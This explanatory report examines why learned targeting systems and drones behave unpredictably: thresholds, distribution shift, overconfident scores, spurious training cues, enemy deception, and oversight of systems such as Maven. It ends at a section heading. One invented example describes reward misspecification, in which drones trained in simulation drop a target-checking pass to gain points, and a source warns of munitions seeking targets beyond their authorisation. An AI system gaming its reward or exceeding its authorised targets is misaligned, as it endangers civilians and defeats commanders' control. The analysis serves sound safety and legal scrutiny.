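# Unpredictable behaviour in learned weapons systems: how it is described and what testing can establish

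## What a learned targeting system does

A learned targeting system is a weapon or targeting tool that relies on a model trained on data to recognise, select or plan targets. The model is a large mathematical function that turns numbers from a sensor into numbers that stand for "tank", "lorry" or "nothing of interest". Engineers choose the function's general form, but instead of writing its rules by hand, they have a computer adjust it until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Armed forces now use such models in drones and munitions, in software that proposes targets to staff officers and, more recently, in tools that answer commanders' questions in ordinary language.

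An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system proposes targets or assessments, and a person then decides. Some autonomous weapons involve no AI at all, as the Turkish outlet Anews points out. A system that depends on a trained model can show unpredictable behaviour, meaning behaviour that the people responsible for it could not anticipate from what they knew of the system and the conditions of use.

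### From camera frame to target

A camera image reaches the software as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. *Project SCOUT* (2026), a paper on an interceptor drone that guards a perimeter against other drones, divides the processing into six stages: handing the frame to the processor, preparing it, running the model, tidying the output and linking it to earlier frames, filtering out implausible results, and passing on the rest. Most camera-based systems follow roughly this order.

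In the detection step, the system runs the model, which proposes boxes around parts of the image and gives each box scores, typically one for each class of object on its list. In a civilian example from *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), software that labels parking spaces gives one case 78% for "parking", 15% for "non-parking", 5% for "car" and 2% for "construction site". A military model might have launchers and ambulances on its list instead. The model computes the 78%, but someone has to measure separately whether detections with that score are right 78 times in 100.

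The software then applies a threshold, the score above which it treats a detection as real. A higher threshold gives fewer false detections but may miss real objects, as *About an Automating Annotation Method for Robot Markers* (2026) explains for YOLO, a widely used family of detection models; a lower one does the reverse. Developers usually choose the threshold by trying several values on images they have set aside. *Detection of Endangered Deer Species Using UAV Imagery* (2025) compares three models on drone images, with chosen thresholds of 0.255, 0.174 and 0.164. A detection with a score of 0.2 would therefore count as a deer under two of the models but not the third. Someone must also set the threshold for a weapon, and so must judge which mistake is worse long before the system encounters any particular target.

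A single frame is weak evidence, so the software links detections from one frame to the next into a track. A detection that leaps across the picture is probably noise, so the software keeps only objects that move plausibly. On a sequence of 1,827 frames, the geometric filter in *Project SCOUT* cut false detections from 30 to none by rejecting those that were out of place. The result is encouraging, but at 30 frames a second the test covered only about a minute of video.

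After tracking, an autonomous weapon sends the target's position to its flight controls and steers towards it. A decision-support system instead shows the position on a screen as a recommendation. The threshold still matters there, because it affects what people look at. The parking software flags cases that score below 70% for an engineer to review and labels the others by itself. A list of proposed targets, by contrast, leaves out whatever scores below the threshold. An officer can strike a false detection off the list, but gets no prompt to look for a launcher or an ambulance that scored too low to appear.

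### Missed detections and false detections

A missed detection occurs when a target is present and the system reports nothing. A false detection occurs when the system reports an object or target that is not there, or takes one kind of object for another. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the system reports. Specificity is the share of non-targets that it correctly leaves alone. *EchoHawk* (2026), a paper on detecting drones by their sound, puts the same quantities as probabilities:

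$$P_d = \Pr(\text{report} \mid \text{target present}), \qquad P_{fa} = \Pr(\text{report} \mid \text{no target}).$$

The probability of detection, $P_d$, is the sensitivity. The specificity is $1 - P_{fa}$, where $P_{fa}$ is the probability of a false alarm. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both $P_d$ and $P_{fa}$, so a claim that a system "finds 95% of targets" means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting. *EchoHawk* therefore also gives $P_d$ at fixed false-alarm rates of 1, 5 and 10%, since people who defend against drones in real operations tolerate few false alarms.

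A model can have high sensitivity and specificity even when most of its reports are wrong. In an invented example, suppose 1,000 vehicles pass under a drone, 20 of them are missile launchers, and the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%.

| | System reports a launcher | System reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 launchers | 19 | 1 (missed detection) |
| 980 other vehicles | 49 (false detections) | 931 |

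Of the 68 launchers the system reports, 19 (28%) are real. This share is low because launchers are rare, and it would be lower still in a city where almost every vehicle is civilian. Researchers call this share precision. In image detection, they usually report it with sensitivity (which they call "recall") and leave out specificity, because a picture has no definite number of empty places to count.

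### How training sets the weights

The adjustable numbers inside a model are its weights. In a neural network, the usual type of model for images, the calculation runs through layers. Each layer computes

$$z^{(l)} = \phi\left(W^{(l)} * z^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right),$$

which is the form that *EchoHawk* gives for its own network. The layer combines the numbers from the layer before, $z^{(l-1)}$, with its weights $W^{(l)}$, adds offsets $b^{(l)}$, and replaces negative results with zero (the function $\phi$). The last layer yields the class scores.

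For training, people label a large number of examples, and the computer runs the model on them and calculates a loss, a single number for how badly the scores fit the labels. A common choice is cross-entropy, which for each example is minus the natural logarithm of the score that the correct class received. If the correct class got 0.78, the loss is about 0.25; if it got 0.05, the loss is about 3. The computer then works out, for every weight $w$, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss $L$, and shifts the weight the other way or the same way accordingly:

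$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Many thousands of repetitions produce the finished weights. Human choices enter here as well. Drones were the minority in the data for *EchoHawk*, so its loss gives the classes different weights to make up for the imbalance.

Developers can also fine-tune a finished model by training it further on one kind of target. In *Project SCOUT*, fine-tuning raised the model's mAP@50 on a particular small drone from 0.878 to 0.955. This measure averages precision over different levels of recall, and it counts a predicted box as correct when its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover.

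The Israeli Harpy, a munition from the late 1980s, follows programmed rules to fly at sources of radar signals. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) places it among older weapons whose simple tracking functions behave predictably. An engineer can point to the condition that makes such a weapon attack and work out what it would do with a different signal. A trained detector, by contrast, has no line of code that defines a launcher. The definition is spread across what are often millions of weights, and the usual way to find out what the model does with a new sort of image is to run it. Errors that nobody foresaw come to light in these runs.

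A drone with a trained recognition model normally carries the model's weights but not the examples used to train it. Popular accounts sometimes blur this distinction. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst cited in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes the AI in drones as comparing camera images with examples loaded beforehand. That description fits navigation by stored pictures of the terrain, which some drones use.

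Retraining changes a model's weights and, with them, its behaviour. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes Mushtra-E, a product of the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt that automates taking in new images, retraining a drone's model and reloading it. One version is for units in the field. A retrained drone looks the same as before, but its earlier test results are for a different model.

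### Recognition models in drones and munitions

Recognition models on board a weapon run the whole sequence in flight. The example with the most public detail is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that a Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station. Ukrainian experts believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station and that software on a cheap Nvidia minicomputer then picked the final target, such as a propane tank. They infer that no human controlled the drones in flight because the drones carried cameras but no antennas and gave off no radio signals.

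Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering below. On this account, the three died because the drone flew badly, so their deaths are not evidence of how well it recognised propane tanks. The evidence comes from one party to the war. Reporters photographed modules from two other drones, but the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three.

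There are other such reports. Bondar judged in April 2026 that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, the V2U drone, because intercepted examples had no parts for operator control. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed claim that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight around mid-2024.

A more limited function, target lock, is already common in Ukrainian drones. The pilot finds the target on the video feed and marks it, and the software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the link in the last seconds. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* that all systems now deployed still involve humans significantly, especially in choosing the target. A drone on target lock is not an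 autonomous weapon as defined here, because a person selected its target. But the same airframe may support both target lock and autonomous attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition, a drone that circles and then crashes into its target, can switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes during use, so one cannot tell from the weapon's name whether a person authorised a particular attack.

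### Decision-support systems

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, proposes targets to people. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, vision models trained on millions of labelled images put yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component recommends a weapon for each target. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

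Palantir says that its software makes no decisions about lethal force and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to *Pentagon prelomio*, an article in the Croatian outlet tportal that cites Reuters. This is the company's description of its own product. The officials whom Harper quotes gave totals but did not explain who approved the targets in those strikes or what the approvers checked.

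When a system recommends targets quickly, "a person decides" could mean anything from a careful check to a glance. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who heads the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping, said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware also repeats a report that one army corps, using about 20 people, came close to the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people split 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds. This is a calculation based on capacity, not a record of how long people actually spend. In a passage that SoylentNews reposts, Whitworth expected Maven to start sending commanders fully machine-generated intelligence by June 2026, with "no human hands" in its dissemination. He was talking about reports rather than strikes, but the person who approves a target may be relying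 on such a report.

### Generative and agentic systems in command

Generative models, the technology behind ChatGPT, produce text rather than the boxes and scores that a detector produces. They usually have no fixed list of object classes, and their answers often reach the user without being checked against a threshold, so sensitivity and specificity are hard to apply to them.

Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, users could work with Maven in natural language through Claude, a model from Anthropic. The arrangement was due to end. Anthropic had demanded that the military not use Claude for fully automated strikes or for tracking US citizens, and the Pentagon had objected. Google, xAI and OpenAI were candidates to take over. The dispute shows which uses Anthropic wanted to rule out, but not how much of a strike plan the model drafts or what a commander verifies before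 acting on it. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

An agentic system is built on a generative model, but it takes actions as well as producing text. It plans steps, uses tools and keeps memory to pursue a goal, as in the US military's "Agent Network" project.

### The legal rules and the checks before use

The law of war applies to the people who use a weapon, whatever its technology, and three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to direct attacks only at the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything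 feasible to avoid or at least reduce harm to them, including verifying the target.

A high class score does not establish that an object is a lawful target. Even if the software in the Zaporizhzhia drone had correctly identified a propane tank, the tank would still have been at a petrol station with civilians around it. The label "propane tank" comes from a training set, but whether the tank is a military objective is a legal question that depends on its use and the circumstances at the time. Viveros Álvarez (2024) argues in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that AI systems may be unable to judge those circumstances properly because their forecasts rest on past behaviour. A system can therefore be highly reliable, in the sense of doing what its makers require under stated conditions, and still lead its users into an unlawful attack.

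States have several ways to examine a system before using it. Test and evaluation means gathering data on the system under stated conditions and judging the data against stated criteria, such as how many launchers the system found and how many buses it mistook for launchers. Certification is an authority's formal finding that the system meets a standard for a stated use. A weapons review is a state's check of whether a new weapon could lawfully be used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct these reviews. Viveros Álvarez wants decision-support systems to go through the same review, although they do not fire weapons themselves.

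*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists legal clearance and safety certification as separate checkpoints. A drone might pass every safety standard for flight and storage and still fail a legal review because its effects cannot be limited to military objectives. But lawyers and certifying authorities seldom run the trials themselves, so they rely on the testers' measurements when their findings depend on how the model behaves.

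## Why learned systems behave in unexpected ways

Testers measure a model on one set of images, but the weapon processes different images in use. Unpredictable behaviour can come from these new images, from how engineers trained the model, from random draws in the surrounding software, or from what people and other machines do with the output. Fixing one of these causes often leaves the others in place.

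### New places, cameras and weather

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a model and those in which it is used. For example, an ordinary image may come from a place, season or camera that was missing from the training data. The model does the same calculations on this image as on any other. But training fitted its weights to the training examples and did not constrain its output for images unlike them, so the model may miss an object or detect one that is not there.

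Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO measured the effect using infrared drone images of vehicles in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026). They trained a detector on three public data sets, then tested it on other images from those sets and on two new sets. One new set, Kust4K, had a similar viewpoint to the training images. The other, VTUAV, was filmed from 5 to 20 metres up, while most of the training images were taken from 40 to 120 metres.

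| Test images | Training on the three original sets | Training that also included real infrared images from the new set |
|---|---|---|
| Original three sets | 63.3 | 63.8 |
| Kust4K | 50.8 | 67.5 |
| VTUAV | 25.6 | 52.3 |

The figures are mean average precision out of 100, averaged over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. VTUAV is harder even without the shift, since the detector reached only 52.3 when its training included VTUAV images. The gap within each row is therefore the fairer measure of the shift, at about 17 points for Kust4K and 27 for VTUAV. Three training runs with different random starts gave nearly the same results, so chance does not explain the gaps.

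Changing the camera can be enough to make a learned detector perform worse. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) used recordings in which two thermal cameras filmed the same drone flights at the same sites. On the second camera's images, a detector trained on the first camera scored 0.459, while one trained on the second scored 0.690. On the first camera's images, the detector trained on the second camera scored 0.614, only slightly below the 0.625 of the one trained on the first. The cameras also had different viewpoints and fields of view, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the camera. An engineer who tested only the transfer from the second camera to the first would not have found the larger loss in the other direction.

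Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, tested three detectors that find people in drone images for search and rescue, using images altered to imitate smoke, rain, dust, floodwater and failing light. They chose each detector's threshold on clear images and then kept it fixed, as a user in the field would have to. Poor light had the most extreme effect. A loss of about 4.5 stops of exposure, which corresponds to dim dusk, reduced recall to zero on both of their data sets, while rain reduced it by at most 11% on one of them. On 300 real night images, only 2 of 759 people were detected. The work is a preprint by two authors at a US high school, but they have published their code and the result for every condition.

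The same experiment shows that people are bad at predicting these failures by intuition. Simulated smoke and dust lowered the contrast of the images by almost the same amount, yet one detector's recall was 0.391 under one and 0.058 under the other. The operator sees only a frame without boxes, which gives no sign of the failure.

### High scores for objects outside the trained classes

A harvester may drive into view of a model whose only classes are "tank", "truck" and "bus". The last layer of the network produces one raw output, $z_i$, for each class. Many classifiers then convert the raw outputs into scores with the softmax formula:

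$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the harvester yields raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0.

| Class | Raw output | $e^{z}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4 | 54.6 | 93.6% |
| Truck | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7% |
| Bus | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

The exponentials add up to 58.3, and 54.6 divided by 58.3 is about 94%. The three scores must add up to 100%, with no share for "none of these". They depend only on the differences between the raw outputs, so raw outputs of −6, −9 and −10 would also give "tank" about 94%.

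The 94% therefore measures the size of one raw output relative to the others. It looks like a probability because the scores are positive and add up to one, but the formula doesn't take into account how often the model is right. Training raises the score of the correct class on labelled examples, but there were no examples of harvesters and no correct class for them.

Many detectors add a "background" class or score every class separately, so that all the target classes can score low at once. This helps if the training images included harvesters, or things much like them, as background. Otherwise the raw outputs for a harvester are still arbitrary, because the weights were fitted to other objects. In the 2025 position paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings gives the military example of a drone that labels a truck as a tank, and calls confident mislabelling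 very common in computer vision.

A detector can also miss an unknown object entirely. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on everyday photographs of objects they had not been trained to recognise. Objects that resembled a trained class, as a fox resembles a dog, were easier to locate but more likely to be mislabelled. The detectors more often missed objects that looked nothing like the trained classes. For a targeting model, the worry is therefore that it will mistake similar-looking vehicles for military ones.

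### Accidental cues in the training data

Training can reduce a model's loss through any pattern in the examples, including one irrelevant to the task. If every tank in the training images stands on grass and every truck on tarmac, the ground distinguishes the two classes as well as the turret does. A model that relies on the ground will classify a truck on grass as a tank.

Radar recognition is a real example. Synthetic aperture radar builds images of the ground in any weather, and for more than 25 years researchers have tested recognition systems on MSTAR, a public set of such images showing ten military vehicles. Deep networks now score about 99% on its standard test. But the vehicles stood in a single grass field, and the paper introducing a newer data set, ATRNet-STAR, criticizes MSTAR's "pseudo-correlation between target and background".

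*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) tests whether a network relies on cues other than the vehicle by giving it only the background or only the vehicle. A network that still identifies the vehicle after the researchers have removed it must be relying on something else. Another control supplies only the shape of the mask, in case the network can identify the vehicle from the outline of the erased area. The paper treats the background effect in MSTAR as already known and repeats the test with a modern network. A score of 99% on MSTAR is therefore weak evidence that a network would recognise the same vehicles parked in a village.

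Cues can also come from the recording equipment. Many thermal videos have timestamps, crosshairs or other markings on the picture. Lenhard and colleagues found that isolated characters on the screen sometimes produced false detections of drones. A designer who cleaned up these markings before fielding the system could therefore change what it detects without changing the model.

### Deception by an enemy

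In war, an enemy may look for inputs that the model handles badly and arrange a scene to produce them, or may have corrupted the training data months earlier. In either case, the model runs normally but returns a wrong answer, possibly with a high confidence score. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) lists both camouflage and false data among the weaknesses that a readiness check should cover.

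Deception works on people as well. Cummings recalls an Iraqi plant with a sign in English identifying it as a baby milk factory. US forces bombed it in the 1991 Gulf War and called the sign a ruse, and people still dispute whether the plant was a legitimate target. But a model exists in many identical copies, so a trick that works on one drone will probably work on every drone with the same weights until someone retrains the model. An error rate from trials is also a poor guide here, because it averages over conditions that were not chosen to cause errors. If a model fails on one scene in a thousand and the enemy can recreate that scene, the model may fail much more often than it did in trials.

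### Rewards that miss what was meant

Engineers train some models by trial and error in a simulator instead of on labelled examples. This method, reinforcement learning, suits tasks such as planning a route or dividing targets among drones. The model receives the simulated situation and outputs an action, and the simulator returns a reward, a number the engineers have defined. Training then adjusts the model's weights to favour actions that led to more reward, so anything the engineers left out of the reward does not affect the weights.

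In an invented example, a group of drones earns 10 points for each radar it destroys and loses 5 for each drone shot down. Drones that fly an extra pass to check their target destroy three radars and lose two drones, for 20 points. Drones that attack at the first signal destroy four and lose one, for 35. Training therefore removes the checking pass. If the simulator contains only enemy radars, skipping the check does no harm in testing and the model's scores look excellent, but near a civilian airport the same behaviour sends a drone into a weather radar.

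Browne and Bailey have this kind of failure in mind when they write that a loitering munition must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires and must not "creatively" look for targets outside its authorisation. They cite no fielded munition that has done so, but concede that complete assurance that a system will meet these requirements in an open-ended environment is arguably impossible.

### Randomness and unpredictability

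A trained neural network is a fixed list of weights and a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, so it produces the same scores each time it is given the same image. Cummings writes that neural networks are non-deterministic, meaning that their outputs differ every time they run, even on the same input, but this is wrong as a general statement. Wood and Rebera (2026) note in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that many narrow uses of AI are deterministic.

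A learned model is fixed once training ends, but there are several likely reasons why people think it behaves randomly. Training itself usually involves chance, because the weights start from random values and the examples arrive in random order, so two training runs produce somewhat different models. Graphics processors may also add numbers in a varying order, which changes the last decimal places and can tip a score that lies almost exactly on the threshold. In live video, the box a model draws around a parked truck may flicker on and off because successive frames are never quite identical, and the model gives different answers to different inputs.

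Generative models often use deliberate randomness. A language model computes a raw output for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software converts these outputs into probabilities with softmax and draws the next word at random according to those probabilities. With the raw outputs from the harvester example, it would write "tank" in about 94 of 100 runs and "truck" or "bus" in the other six. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so one unlikely draw can change the rest of a report. Operators can turn off the random draw so that the software always picks the most probable word. The report is then the same each time, barring rounding differences, but it may still contain fabrications, often called hallucinations.

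Image generators also use random draws. Eker and colleagues used one to turn ordinary aerial photographs into artificial infrared images. For a single photograph, changing the random starting numbers altered the apparent temperature of roads and vehicles but not the layout of the scene.

Randomness and unpredictability are separate properties. A fair die is random, but anyone can predict how often it will show a six. A fixed recognition model involves no chance, yet its makers may not know how it will classify a harvester until they test it on one. Running it again on the same photograph gives the same result, so they learn nothing more by repeating the test. Wood and Rebera attribute this unpredictability to opacity, meaning that users, and often developers, cannot follow how a large network gets from an input to an output. Users and developers may therefore not know which mistakes are possible,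 and so cannot write limits on use that would avoid them.

### Interaction with other systems and people

A model can do exactly what its testers measured and still contribute to an outcome that nobody expected. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an armed system on a border mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side also has an automated system, that system then detects real incoming fire. Each system may have passed its own trials, because the exchange arises only when the two face each other.

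The consequences of a decision-support system's error depend heavily on the person who reads its output. Wood and Rebera imagine a recognition system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard checks the footage, sees no weapon, and takes no action. Nobody can make that check for an autonomous weapon beyond radio range. A guard can also fail to make it, and Wood and Rebera mention automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. Browne and Bailey add that military operators have at times trusted automation blindly and at other times rejected its advice outright.

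A heavier workload can lead an officer to approve more false targets even if the model does not change. As an invented example, suppose a tenth of the targets a system proposes are false. An officer who reviews 20 proposals an hour catches nine out of ten of the false ones, and so approves a false target about once every five hours. At 200 proposals an hour, the same officer catches only half of the false ones and approves ten false targets an hour. In this example, ten times as many proposals lead to fifty times as many wrong approvals.

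### Average error rates and single cases

Testers may know a system's average error rate and still be unable to tell which cases it will get wrong. If 5% of its proposals are false, an officer with 100 proposals can expect about five false ones without knowing which they are. Similarly, gunners know the usual spread of their shells but not where the next one will land. However, one shell's scatter is mostly independent of the next shell's, while a model's errors tend to repeat. If it mistakes one harvester for a tank, it will probably do the same with the next harvester of that make.

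The average also depends on the mix of scenes in the test. In one test by Lenhard and colleagues, the detector missed 53.7% of all drones.

| Background | Share of drones missed |
|---|---|
| Water | 11.9% |
| Sky | 22.2% |
| Mountains | 51.1% |
| Jungle | 58.2% |
| Buildings | 64.3% |
| Urban areas | 67.8% |

The average of 53.7% may be far too pessimistic for someone guarding a harbour and is too optimistic for someone guarding a city centre. Breaking the results down by setting is much more useful, but it does not show how the detector will perform in a single case. In the mountain scenes, for example, the detector found drones more reliably against open sky than against forested slopes. Temperature also had an effect, with a miss rate of 65.3% for drones about as warm as their surroundings and 37.7% for the rest.

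Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty behind such errors. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the data, for instance when a distant tank and a distant truck produce the same few blurred pixels. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more or better data can reduce it. Cummings points out that the two can be hard to separate in neural networks. A user who sees a wrong box on the screen usually cannot tell whether further training would have prevented it. The legal duty to verify a target applies to the particular attack, so the attacker must still verify the target even if the system is very accurate on average.

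### What retraining has improved

The TNO results suggest that retraining on images from the place of use is the most effective remedy for distribution shift, but this requires such images and people to label them. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, Fang, Jeon and colleagues tested a method that needs only simpler labels. They trained four types of detector on aerial images from New Zealand or from a public collection called DOTA, and tested them on images of Utah at the same resolution. Average precision was between 50.4% and 71.4%. They then took Utah images labelled only for whether a vehicle was present, generated artificial Utah images from them, and retrained the detectors. Average precision rose to between 67.1% and 75.7%.

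Other attempts at adaptation made detectors worse. One of the four detectors, trained on New Zealand alone, scored 53.1% in Utah. Three published methods that adapt this type of detector with unlabelled images lowered its score to between 29.0% and 49.2%. In the TNO experiment, one image generator sometimes moved the vehicles while converting photographs to infrared, so the labels no longer matched, and the detector did worse than with no added images. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks cannot separate the causes of a drop in performance between regions. An engineer who does not know whether roads, roofs or light caused the drop in Utah cannot predict how a detector will do in the next region.

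More training data for some classes can hurt recognition of others. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* reports that a network gets worse at recognising a vehicle when the training data include the radar angle used in the test for most vehicles but not for that one. The network then mistakes most images of that vehicle for vehicles it was trained on at that angle. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that, similarly, a weapon trained on many landscapes but repeatedly tuned on European test ranges may lose performance in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical images.

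Military developers also lack real images. *YOLOatr* (2025), a paper on infrared target recognition, attributes the shortage of large labelled sets to confidentiality. Simulated images can partly make up for this. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) trained on the output of two radar simulators and reached almost 88% accuracy on the real MSTAR images. The best networks reach 99%, although part of the difference may come from the grass in the MSTAR images. Training on simulated darkness transferred less well to real images. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors on mildly darkened images, recall on much darker ones rose from zero to between 0.06 and 0.19, but the gain did not extend to real night images.

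### What calibration and checks for unfamiliar inputs miss

Calibration adjusts the scores to match observed frequencies, so about 74% of all detections with a score of 74% should be right. A common method divides the raw outputs by a constant before applying softmax, and engineers choose the constant using labelled images kept out of training. With a constant of 2, the outputs 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the score for "tank" drops from 94% to 74%. This corrects general overconfidence, but the system still classifies the harvester as a tank, with the same 74% score as a real tank that produced the same outputs.

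Calibration also holds only for conditions like those in the labelled images. It can fail when targets are rarer than they were in those images, just as rarity lowered the share of real launchers in the earlier example. If a score of 94% is perfectly calibrated where half the vehicles are tanks, the odds that such a detection is right are 94 to 6. Where only one vehicle in 50 is a tank, there are 49 other vehicles for each tank, so the odds fall to 94 to 294 (6 × 49). The detection is then right about 24% of the time, even if every tank and truck looks exactly as it did in the test.

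Detection of unfamiliar inputs is aimed directly at objects like the harvester. The software computes a second score for each detection, meant to be high for familiar objects and low for others, and rejects detections that score below a second threshold. One such score, based on what researchers call energy, is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw outputs. It is about 4.1 for raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0, and about −5.9 for −6, −9 and −10, so it distinguishes two cases to which softmax gives the same probabilities. But if the harvester and a real tank both produce 4, 1 and 0, they get the same score and the software accepts both.

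Such methods also miss objects that the detector does not detect. Montoya and colleagues found that a detector trained on driving scenes made no detections in 59% of the images in one part of the standard benchmark. The usual quality measures for these methods count only detections, so those images did not affect the published results.

A newer method, *SAM3-O2D2* (2026), uses a second, general-purpose image model to search the picture for the classes the detector was trained on. If the second model finds none of them where the detector reported an object, the method treats that detection as unfamiliar. This adds an independent check, but the method wrongly flags a familiar object as unfamiliar whenever the second model misses it.

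Someone also has to decide what happens after the system flags something unfamiliar. *RUNA* (2025), which uses driverless cars as its example, suggests alerting the driver to take control. A drone without a radio link cannot alert anyone, so its designers must choose in advance whether it breaks off the attack. If it breaks off at everything unfamiliar, it will abandon real targets that look unusual, and its users may be tempted to lower the second threshold.

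## How armed forces, states and campaigners describe unpredictable behaviour

Officers, lawyers, engineers and campaigners judge the same event by different standards. If a drone mistook a harvester for a tank and destroyed it, a US officer would report an unintended engagement. A lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, would ask whether the people who launched the drone could have anticipated what it would hit. An engineer would want to know how often the detector makes this mistake, and a campaigner might object that no person chose the target.

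These differences have mattered most in Geneva, where states have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In 2026 delegates argued over whether a future agreement should require such weapons to be "predictable", "reliable" or "explainable", and some complained that the terms had no shared meaning.

### Failure and unintended engagement in US policy

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. One of the directive's stated aims is to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful.

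Its glossary defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or a system's inability to perform as intended or designed. Possible causes include human error, software faults, lost communications, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. A decoy that fools a drone therefore causes a failure even if every part of the drone works.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

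A system can fail without causing an unintended engagement, as when a drone's camera stops working and the drone falls into an empty field. An unintended engagement without a failure is harder to classify. If trials show that one in 50 of a munition's detections is false, and a commander accepts that rate, a false detection may later lead the munition to hit a bus. That is an unintended engagement, but the makers can argue that the munition performed to specification. If a drone takes a route that nobody expected and then destroys the right tank, neither term clearly applies, although the drone's behaviour was unpredictable. An armed force that records only failures and unintended engagements may miss surprises that end well but could have warned it of worse ones.

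Intent is also hard to apply as a standard for autonomous weapons because, as Anews notes, the operator may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. An operator who sends a weapon to attack tanks in a valley intends to hit tanks as a class, but the weapon's model may classify a harvester as a tank. Under the directive, the operator's intention counts rather than the model's classification, so striking the harvester would be an "unintended engagement". That label leaves open whether anyone should have foreseen the mistake.

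### Reliability in British, NATO and Chinese documents

The British Ministry of Defence prefers the words "reliable" and "dependable". Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires AI-enabled systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and the ministry titled its more detailed 2024 rules *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Under NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI, systems are to have explicit, well-defined uses, and the allies are to test their reliability within those uses throughout each system's life.

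Reliability, the rate at which a system works correctly under stated conditions, is different from predictability. A detector that never finds people at dusk is unreliable at that time, but a user who knows this can plan around it. A reliable detector makes few errors, but those errors may still surprise its user.

NATO's separate principle of governability covers the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour. This assumes that somebody can see the behaviour and communicate with the system in time. Ukrainian experts believe the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia carried no antennas, in which case nobody could have switched them off.

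In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, China put forward a narrower idea, describing "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five characteristics: they are lethal, work without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, have indiscriminate effects, and "evolve", meaning they learn from their surroundings and extend their abilities beyond what people expected. A detector with fixed weights does not evolve in this sense, however badly it performs in a new landscape. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, a ban based on this description would exclude almost every learned system now in use.

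### UNIDIR's three kinds of predictability

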